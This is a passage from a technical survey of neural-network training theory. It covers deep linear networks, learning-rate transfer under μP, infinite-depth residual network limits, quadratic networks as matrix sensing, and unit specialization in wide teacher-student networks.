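The first two terms give the same squared weight error as in linear regression, 0.406. The last term, which is absent in linear regression, adds a variance of $\eta^2C_b(0,0)/\nu=0.0625\times1.625/\nu$, or $0.102/\nu$. The weight error is 0.508 with as many hidden units as inputs, and 0.813 with a quarter as many. This extra error arises because $q$ random vectors $w_j$ do not cover $d$ directions evenly, so the first step moves the weights too far in some directions and not far enough in others.

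The three contributions are a bias, a variance from limited data and a variance from limited width. Averaging the predictions of many networks with different starting weights would remove the variance from limited width. In later steps the bias itself depends on $\delta$ and $\nu$ through the response functions, so even an average over infinitely many narrow networks learns differently from a wide one.

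### Why the equations close, and what linearity costs

Every equation above is linear in the noise, so $v$, $b$, $\Delta$, $h$ and $a$ stay Gaussian, and matrix algebra gives their covariances without sampling. Storing the functions takes on the order of $T^2$ numbers per layer, whatever the values of $n$, $d$ and $q$. Each additional hidden layer adds one forward and one backward equation, of the same form as those for $h$ and $a$.

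Training is still nonlinear, because the coefficients $C_a$ and $C_b$ depend on what the network has learned. In plain linear regression one can solve for the response functions first and the correlations afterwards. Here, as Bordelon and Pehlevan point out in their review, the two have to be solved together, and a push at step 5 has a different effect from the same push at step 50. With unlimited data and width, gradient flow reduces to one equation for the learned fraction $c$ of the target:

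$$\frac{dc}{dt}=2\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2c^2}\;(1-c).$$

The 2022 paper found the same equation for mutually orthogonal training inputs. For small $\gamma_0$, the rate stays at 2 and learning is exponential, as with a fixed kernel. With $\gamma_0=3$, the rate rises to 6.3 by the end of training, because both layers grow along the target direction and each speeds up the other. For very large $\gamma_0$, the curve becomes S-shaped.

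However, a deep linear network can represent only linear functions. On labels $y=z^2$, where $z$ is the hidden projection, its best prediction is always zero, since it has no bias term. The theory therefore does not cover the hard directions that a nonlinear network can find. For $\delta>1$, any minimum of the training loss gives the least-squares solution, so the final test error is the same as in linear regression at every width and depth. The model can still explain the path that training takes and how fast it proceeds.

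### Learning rates that transfer between sizes

Practitioners often tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one, which saves a lot of computation. This works only if the best learning rate stays the same as the network grows, and it is useful only if the larger network performs better. Bordelon and Pehlevan looked for a solvable model with both properties.

The effect of width depends on how $\gamma_0$ scales. In the maximal update parameterization, or μP, $\gamma_0$ stays fixed as the width grows. In both the equations and simulations, μP networks with four hidden layers learned faster as $\nu$ increased, and the best learning rate stayed about the same. In the neural tangent parameterization, $\gamma_0$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt\nu$. The best learning rate rose with width, and wider networks could train more slowly.

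The equation for $c$ shows where the shift comes from. Near the end of training the rate is $2\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2}$, and a discrete step is stable only if $\eta$ times this rate is below 2. For $\gamma_0=8$ the limit is $\eta=0.12$. Making the network four times as wide in the neural tangent parameterization halves $\gamma_0$ to 4, and the limit rises to 0.24. For strong feature learning and $L$ layers of weights, the estimated limit grows like $\nu^{1-1/L}$, which for two layers is $\sqrt\nu$. Once $\gamma_0$ is small the network is nearly lazy and the limit stops moving. (These figures leave out the corrections for finite width.)

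This is a good explanation of a pattern first seen in practical networks, but it is tested in a narrow setting, with isotropic Gaussian inputs, a linear target and plain gradient descent. The setting does not include the adaptive optimizers or normalization layers that large models use.

### Repeated data, fresh data and unequal variances

Networks fit a small training set faster than a large one. If training goes on too long, the test error can rise and then fall as the amount of data grows, as in double descent. When each step uses a fresh batch of size proportional to $d$, $\Delta$ has no memory term and the noise $u$ is independent from step to step. Small batches slow training down but leave no permanent error as long as training is stable, and the test error falls steadily as width and batch size increase.

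For inputs whose variances fall as a power of their rank, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived an approximate version, which became accurate once the width and the batch size reached about 16. If a network with a fixed kernel has a test error that falls like $t^{-p}$, a very wide network that learns features achieves

$$t^{-2p/(1+p)}\quad\text{for }p<1,\qquad t^{-p}\quad\text{for }p\ge1 .$$

For $p=0.5$ the exponent improves from 0.5 to 0.67, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about 32 times as long instead of 100 times. On such hard tasks much of the target lies in directions of low variance, which take long to learn, and the kernel keeps growing while the network learns them. Earlier work had found these exponents for one hidden layer. Deeper linear networks have the same exponents, so adding depth does not improve them. The exponents come from a self-consistency argument, and simulations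 support them.

### Residual networks and the limit of infinite depth

In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so a linear block multiplies the signal by $I+\epsilon W$, where $W$ is a random matrix whose entries initially have variance $1/q$. After $L$ blocks, the average squared signal has grown by a factor of $(1+\epsilon^2)^L$. This factor is about a billion for $\epsilon=1$ and 30 blocks, but it stays below 4.8 at any depth for $\epsilon=1.25/\sqrt L$. In simulations of linear residual networks, the best learning rate moved by several orders of magnitude with depth when $\epsilon=1$ and hardly at all when $\epsilon=1.25/\sqrt L$, and the equations reproduced both results. These equations take more computation to solve than the earlier ones, because the signal carried along the blocks links every layer to every other one and the response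 functions depend on a pair of layers as well as a pair of times.

That calculation takes $n$, $d$ and $q$ to infinity together and then the depth, for a fixed number of steps. It has no proof. Results from 2026 prove limits for residual networks, but with other sizes growing:

| Result | Blocks | What grows | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025 | linear, scaled by $1/\sqrt L$ | $n$, $d$, $q$, then $L$ | number of steps |
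| *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* | linear, scaled by $1/\sqrt L$ | $q$ and $L$ in any order | $n$, $d$, number of steps |
| Chaintron and colleagues, March 2026 | two-layer nonlinear, scaled by $1/L$ | $L$, block width, embedding dimension | $n$, number of steps |
| Chaintron and colleagues, November 2026 | two-layer nonlinear, scaled by $1/L$ | the same, with bounds that do not depend on $n$ or $d$ | number of steps |

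*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* trains only the residual matrices, and its main text uses a single training example $(x,y)$. The output converges in probability to the same number whether width or depth grows first. After one step, this number is $e\,\eta\,y\lVert x\rVert^2/d$, where $e$ is the limit of $(1+1/L)^L$. However, the mean squared output after that step goes to infinity with depth at any fixed width, because rare draws of the starting weights produce enormous gradients. Clipping the gradients prevents this, and the typical error is then at most of order $1/\sqrt q+1/\sqrt L$.

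The kind of limit depends on how the blocks are scaled. With a factor of $1/\sqrt L$, the random parts of the $L$ blocks add up to noise of order one, which remains at infinite depth. With a factor of $1/L$, the noise is only of order $1/\sqrt L$ and vanishes, leaving only what the blocks have learned.

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a limit for the second case. Their blocks are small two-layer networks of width $M$ with a smooth activation function, acting on a signal of dimension $D$. After a fixed number of steps of clipped gradient descent, the distance to the limit is at most of order

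$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac{D}{LM}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt D},$$

provided that $D$ and $\log L$ grow no faster than $M$. Even with the best shape the bound falls only like the number of parameters to the power $-1/6$, so halving it takes 64 times as many parameters. Experiments with tanh blocks, ten examples and 15 steps showed the same rate for the hidden signals. The outputs converged somewhat faster. The constants grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps and examples, so the theorem is of no use for a long run on a large data set.

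The limit in that paper still had the usual form, with correlation and response functions linking all past steps. In *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026), Chaintron, Chizat and Maass showed that it is ordinary gradient descent on an explicit model, in which the signal $h$ flows through a continuous depth $s$ from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{\partial h(s,x)}{\partial s}=\mathbb E\big[v(s)\,\sigma\big(u(s)\cdot h(s,x)\big)\big].$$

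The expectation is over the weights $u$ and $v$ of a random hidden unit, which are Gaussian at initialization. Memory terms appear only when one averages out these initial weights. The new proof also drops the requirement that $D$ grow no faster than $M$, and needs only that $D$ be much smaller than $LM$, up to logarithmic factors. It uses an argument that the language model GPT-6 Astra found from a single prompt.

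The bounds of Chaintron and colleagues hold for any number of examples, but this does not make the result a theory of the proportional regime. The limiting model takes the data distribution or the actual training set as its input, so one still has to train it to learn how much it overfits. The size of the input matters as well. The last term of the new bound is

$$\min_{r\le D}\Big[\Big(\sum_{j>r}\lambda_j\Big)^{1/2}+\sqrt{r/D}\,\Big],$$

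where the $\lambda_j$ are eigenvalues of a covariance matrix of the data. If a few of them dominate, a moderate $D$ is enough. For isotropic inputs they are all about $1/d$, and the term is then about $\sqrt{d/D}$ for $D$ above $d$. At $D=100d$ it is 0.1, but when $D$ is comparable to $d$ it does not shrink at all, however large the network becomes.

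## Nonlinear networks about as wide as their input

Deep linear networks keep their exact equations when the width grows with the input, because everything in those equations stays Gaussian. For nonlinear networks, even those with two layers, nobody has found a short list of equations that covers all of training. Two partial solutions appeared in 2026. One covers all of training but only for networks with a quadratic activation function. The other allows almost any activation function but stops being exact when individual units start to match units of the target.

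### Too many overlaps

Saad and Solla's equations track fifteen overlaps when the student and the teacher have three hidden units each. With 1,000 units each, they track 1,000,000 overlaps between student and teacher and 500,500 more within the student. If the input also has 1,000 entries, the student has only 1,000,000 first-layer weights, so describing it by its overlaps takes more numbers than listing those weights.

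Most of these overlaps are tiny, but a theory has to include them. If each weight vector is scaled to have an overlap of 1 with itself, two random vectors have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$. At fixed width, these small overlaps become negligible as $d$ grows. But when $q$ grows with $d$, each student unit has $q$ such overlaps with the teacher, and their squares add up to about $q/d$.

A large width causes no difficulty if the input dimension is much larger. For that case, *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) predicts the error of trained networks from a small number of averages.

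The amount of data also has to change, because a target network whose width is proportional to $d$ has on the order of $d^2$ weights, and learning it takes on the order of $d^2$ examples. With $n$ only proportional to $d$, the best possible predictor does no better than linear regression, as Nguyen and Barbier (2026) note in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*.

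### Quadratic networks and matrix sensing

In January 2026, Martin, Biroli and Bach analysed the quadratic case in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*. Their network squares the projection onto each weight vector and subtracts the average:

$$f(x)=\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^q\frac{(w_j\cdot x)^2-\lVert w_j\rVert^2}{\sqrt d}=\operatorname{Tr}(XZ),\qquad X=\frac{xx^\top-I}{\sqrt d},\qquad Z=\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^q w_jw_j^\top .$$

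The weights affect the output only through the $d\times d$ matrix $Z$. If $W$ is the $d\times q$ matrix with columns $w_j/\sqrt q$, then $Z=WW^\top$, and multiplying $W$ on the right by any rotation leaves $Z$ unchanged. No amount of data can therefore identify the individual units of a quadratic target. Training can at best recover the target's matrix $Z_*$ from the labels $y_i=\operatorname{Tr}(X_iZ_*)+\xi_i$, where the noise $\xi_i$ has variance $\tau^2$. Recovering a matrix from noisy linear measurements like these is known as matrix sensing. The problem is linear in $Z$, but gradient flow acts on $W$, and the loss is not convex in $W$.

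The limit keeps three ratios fixed: $\alpha=n/d^2$, the width ratio $\kappa=q/d$, and the target's width ratio $\kappa_*$. (Here $\alpha$ is not the number of examples per weight, as it was for Montanari and Urbani.)

For the derivation, Martin and colleagues also replace the data matrix $X$ with a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussians that have the same variances, $1/d$ off the diagonal and $2/d$ on it. The real $X$ has about $d^2/2$ different entries, all computed from the same $d$ numbers. The replacement is plausible because each label is a sum of contributions from many eigenvectors of $Z_*$, so it is nearly Gaussian anyway. The replacement would be wrong for a target with a single hidden unit, whose label is the square of one Gaussian. In simulations with $d=150$, training on the real and the replaced data gave very similar curves, with slight differences that Martin and colleagues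 attribute to the finite size.

### Equations that still contain a matrix

For the squared loss and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared weights, the mean-field equation is

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=2\left(\int_0^tR(t,s)\big[Z_*-Z(s)+\mathcal G(s)\big]\,ds\right)W(t)-2\lambda W(t).$$

The bracket contains the remaining error in the matrix and a symmetric Gaussian noise $\mathcal G$ caused by limited data. The off-diagonal entries of $\mathcal G$ have variance $1/(4\alpha d)$ times the current test error, so the noise shrinks as the network learns. The response function $R$ consists of an immediate effect and a memory of order $1/\alpha$. Both the noise and the memory disappear with unlimited data, as they do at fixed width.

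The self-consistency conditions involve only averages such as $\operatorname{Tr}(Z(t)Z(s))/d$, as in the equations for fixed width, but the representative object is still a full $d\times q$ matrix instead of a single row. So averaging removes the $n$ individual training examples from the description, but the full network remains. The network's output on a typical training example stays Gaussian throughout training, unlike in a nonlinear network of fixed width.

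Martin and colleagues also give versions for other losses, discrete steps and a trained second layer, but they do not analyse the last one.

### Where training ends

With a positive penalty, simulations suggest that the network forgets its starting point. Martin and colleagues therefore assume that the memory becomes short and the noise settles to a constant matrix. The equation then simplifies to

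$$\frac{dW}{dt}=2r\big(Z_*+\sqrt\xi\,\mathcal G-WW^\top\big)W-2\lambda W,\qquad \xi=\frac{\text{test error}}{4\alpha},$$

where $r$ is the total response and $\mathcal G$ is now a fixed Gaussian matrix with off-diagonal variance $1/d$. This is an Oja flow, a differential equation originally proposed as a model of principal component analysis, and it has an explicit solution. The network behaves as if it had seen one noisy copy of the target matrix. It subtracts $\lambda/r$ from every eigenvalue of that copy, keeps the $q$ largest results and sets any negative ones to zero. For example, with a width of three and a shift of 0.5, eigenvalues of 3, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2 become 2.5, 0.7, 0 and 0.

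Random matrix theory gives the eigenvalues of the noisy copy, so two scalar equations for $\xi$ and $r$ determine the final test error. Describing the end point therefore no longer requires the high-dimensional matrix, but describing the training that leads there still does.

The width matters only up to a threshold, which can be well below $d$. Above it, some of the $q$ available eigenvalues are zero, and gradient flow reaches the best solution that any quadratic network could reach under this penalty. Below the threshold, the network uses all its rank and converges more slowly. In the simplified equation, the squared distance to the end point falls like $1/t$, compared with $1/t^3$ above the threshold.

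Without label noise, letting the penalty go to zero after training has converged gives the number of examples needed to recover the target exactly. For a target of width $0.3d$, the formulas of Martin and colleagues give these values of $n/d^2$:

| Student width | Vanishing penalty | No penalty (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3d$ | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| $0.35d$ | 0.299 | 0.289 |
| $0.65d$ or more | 0.327 | 0.378 |

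At matching widths, the threshold equals the number of free parameters in a matrix of that rank, which is $\kappa_*-\kappa_*^2/2$ in units of $d^2$. A wider student needs more data, but at most 28% more with a vanishing penalty. The penalty helps wide students because the sum of squared weights equals the sum of the eigenvalues of $Z$, and keeping that sum small favours low-rank matrices.

Training with no penalty at all is harder to describe. When there are too few examples to determine the solution, the final error depends on the size of the starting weights, so the short-memory assumption fails. The last column of the table gives a formula that Martin and colleagues conjectured from many simulations. They also conjecture that, with enough examples, the starting weights no longer affect the result, which agrees with that of a vanishing penalty.

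Double descent reappears when the labels are noisy. Under a weak penalty, the test error can peak at the largest number of examples whose labels the network can still fit exactly. The predicted curves match simulations with $d=100$. Overfitting sets in on the same time scale as learning, whereas Montanari and Urbani found two widely separated scales. One likely reason is that the activation function, a centred square, has no linear part that the network could learn early.

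The proofs cover only the Oja flow, including its convergence rates and its response to small pushes. The mean-field equation comes from a physics calculation, and the short-memory assumption and the equivalence of the two kinds of data are unproved. Narrow students call for particular caution because the average response of the simplified end point to a small push grows like $\log d$. Simulations with narrow students still agree closely with the predictions.

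### Following the distribution of overlaps

For other activation functions, the individual units do matter. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues studied a student and a teacher that both have $q$ units and compute

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt q}\sum_{i=1}^q\sigma\big(w_i\cdot x/\sqrt d\big).$$

The output weights stay fixed, the labels have no noise, and each step uses one new Gaussian input. Training rescales the weight matrix after every step to keep its total length constant.

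The analysis starts by splitting the activation function into Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under a Gaussian input:

$$\sigma(z)=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{\mu_\ell}{\ell!}\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(z),\qquad \mu_\ell=\mathbb E\big[\sigma(z)\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(z)\big].$$

The first few are $1$, $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. If two projections have correlation $\omega$, their degree-$\ell$ parts contribute $\omega^\ell$ times a constant to the loss. Adding this up over all pairs of units gives

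$$\text{test error}=\sum_{\ell\ge1}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\big(Q_\ell^*-2M_\ell+Q_\ell\big),\qquad M_\ell=\frac1q\sum_{i,j}\Omega_{ij}^\ell ,$$

where $\Omega_{ij}$ is the overlap between student unit $i$ and teacher unit $j$. The numbers $Q_\ell$ and $Q_\ell^*$ are the same sums for overlaps within the student and within the teacher. The error thus depends on the distribution of the overlaps and not on which pair of units has which overlap.

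The formula also shows why the student learns low and high degrees differently. The $q^2$ random overlaps between student and teacher, each of size $1/\sqrt d$, contribute about $q/d$ to $M_2$ but only about $q/d^{3/2}$ or less to $M_3$ and beyond. The student can therefore learn the linear and quadratic parts of the target through many tiny, coordinated changes. With $q=d=400$, for instance, learning the quadratic part raises the typical overlap only from 0.05 to 0.07. Learning the higher-degree parts requires some overlaps to reach order one.

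### The early stage

The linear part comes first, and its equations close without any assumption about the distribution:

$$M_1(t+1)=M_1(t)+\frac{2\eta\mu_1^2}{d}\big(Q_1^*-M_1(t)\big),\qquad Q_1(t+1)=Q_1(t)+\frac{4\eta\mu_1^2}{d}\big(M_1(t)-Q_1(t)\big).$$

For ReLU, $\mu_1=1/2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between $M_1$ and its target halves about every $14d$ steps.

The quadratic part takes on the order of $d^2/\eta$ steps. Its equations contain sums over loops of three overlaps, which $M_2$ and $Q_2$ do not determine. Zhou and colleagues assume that any small group of overlaps, excluding the overlap of a unit with itself, is jointly Gaussian, and that two overlaps are correlated only if they share a unit. These assumptions make all the sums functions of the first two moments, so $M_2$ and $Q_2$ follow a closed pair of equations.

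At the end of this stage, the student has learned the quadratic approximation of the teacher, and the test error stalls at

$$2\Big(\mathbb E\,\sigma(z)^2-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2-\tfrac12\mu_2^2\Big).$$

For ReLU this error is 0.0225, compared with 0.68 at the start, so about 97% of the error disappears before any student unit resembles a particular teacher unit. At that point, as in a quadratic network, the student's weights match the teacher's only up to a rotation.

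In simulations with $q=400$ and $d=100$, the predicted error closely followed the actual error down to this plateau for ReLU, tanh and ELU (a smooth variant of ReLU). For a quadratic activation function, the prediction stayed accurate until the error reached zero.

### When units specialize

Specialization begins when a substantial fraction of student units reach overlaps of order one with individual teacher units. Its timing depends on the specialization exponent $r$, the smallest degree above two for which $\mu_r\neq0$. For ReLU, half of each even Gaussian moment lies on the positive side, so

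$$\mu_3=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[z^4]-\tfrac32\,\mathbb E[z^2]=\tfrac32-\tfrac32=0,\qquad \mu_4=\frac{8-6\times2+3}{\sqrt{2\pi}}=-0.40 .$$

ReLU therefore has $r=4$, while tanh and ELU have $r=3$.

Once the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts, they no longer pull on the overlaps. An overlap $\omega$ then grows approximately as

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}\propto\frac{\eta}{qd}\,\omega^{r-1}.$$

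Small overlaps grow extremely slowly, so nearly all the time passes before $\omega$ is large. What counts is the largest of a unit's $q$ initial overlaps, which is about $\sqrt{(\log q)/q}$. Integrating from there gives the number of steps at a fixed learning rate:

| Stage | General order | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear part | $q$ | $q$ | $q$ |
| Quadratic part | $q^2$ | $q^2$ | absent, since $\mu_2=0$ |
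| Specialization | $q^{1+r/2}/(\log q)^{(r-2)/2}$ | $q^3/\log q$ | $q^{5/2}/\sqrt{\log q}$ |

The learning rate cannot stay fixed for ever-larger networks, however. Random gradients lengthen the weight vectors, and the rescaling after each step then shrinks every overlap. For this shrinkage not to cancel the growth, the learning rate has to fall like $\big((\log q)/q\big)^{(r-2)/2}$. The specialization time then becomes

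$$\tau_{\text{spec}}\sim\frac{q^r}{(\log q)^{r-2}} .$$

For ReLU, going from 200 to 400 units would multiply the time by about 12.5. A single student unit learning a single teacher unit needs only about $d^{r-1}$ examples. The extra factor of $q$ arises because each teacher unit contributes only a small part of the label and each student unit only a small part of the output.

The gradient noise does less damage than this estimate suggests. Most of it disturbs the linear and quadratic parts, which the network quickly corrects, so the disturbances do not build up over the much longer specialization time. Zhou and colleagues call this quadratic shielding. If the correction is fast enough, specialization is faster by a constant factor, about 75 for ReLU, but the power of $q$ stays the same. To test this, they trained 16 copies of one student on different inputs. As predicted, the copies drifted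 apart more slowly over long periods than over short ones.

They also measured specialization times for $r=3$ to 6 in networks with up to $q=d=560$, at a learning rate of 0.1. The times followed the fixed-rate formula in the table. This supports the growth law for the overlaps, but it does not directly test the steeper $q^r$ law, which requires lowering the learning rate as the network grows.

### Where the Gaussian description ends

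At specialization, only about $q$ of the $q^2$ overlaps break away from the Gaussian bulk, but they dominate all the moments from the third upwards. Zhou and colleagues found no closed equations for this transition. A five-variable model of the overlaps, with a bulk and a single moving spike, reproduces training when every student unit starts out partly aligned with its own teacher unit. The model misses the transition entirely when training starts from a random initialization.

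The next stage of training depends on the activation function. Above degree two, ReLU has only even terms, so a student unit can line up with a teacher unit or point the opposite way. With fixed output weights, the reversed units stay wrong and training gets stuck. With tanh, some student units temporarily cancel each other, but all eventually align correctly. ELU avoids both the reversed units and the temporary cancellation.

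The specialization time is an unproven estimate. It assumes that the moments are predictable throughout training, which researchers have proved only for networks with few hidden units, and that the competing terms in the equation for $\omega$ do not cancel its growth. The assumption of fresh data at every step is even more restrictive. Dandi and colleagues showed that reusing data can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to find a direction, so the exponent may differ when a network trains repeatedly on a fixed data set.

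### What this means for deep networks

Han and Imaizumi could replace the deeper weight matrices with deterministic ones because their size was fixed. If the width grows with the input, the deeper layers become large random matrices too, and each would need its own noise and memory, as in the deep linear theory. Zhou and colleagues show that overlaps can stay nearly Gaussian for a while in a nonlinear network, so similar equations might describe early training in deep networks, though they would have to fail once units specialize.

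In the quadratic case, one can instead keep a large matrix in the equations and simplify only the end point, but this approach relies on eigenvalues. With an activation function of higher degree, the unknown becomes a tensor (an array with three or more indices), and the Oja flow and its explicit solution are no longer available. Martin and colleagues describe the resulting dynamics as a new mathematical challenge.

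More is known about what a deep network could learn in principle. For two layers, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) found the same sequence with increasing data that Zhou and colleagues found with increasing time. The student's units align with the teacher's only above a critical number of examples, where the error suddenly drops. Nguyen and Barbier extended the calculation to two hidden layers with widths $q_1$ and $q_2$ proportional to $d$, for activation functions without a quadratic part. Even the best possible method learns nothing about either layer until the number of examples reaches a threshold proportional to $q_1d$. At this threshold, the first layer and the strongest features of the second both become learnable in a single jump. With more data, the error falls like $q_1d/n$.

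These calculations are also heuristic, and they don't show whether gradient descent can find the solution. With one hidden layer, on the order of $q^2$ examples contain enough information to identify the units, but training on fresh examples requires at least about $q^3/\log q$ of them, by the estimate above. Nobody has derived the corresponding training time for two wide hidden layers.
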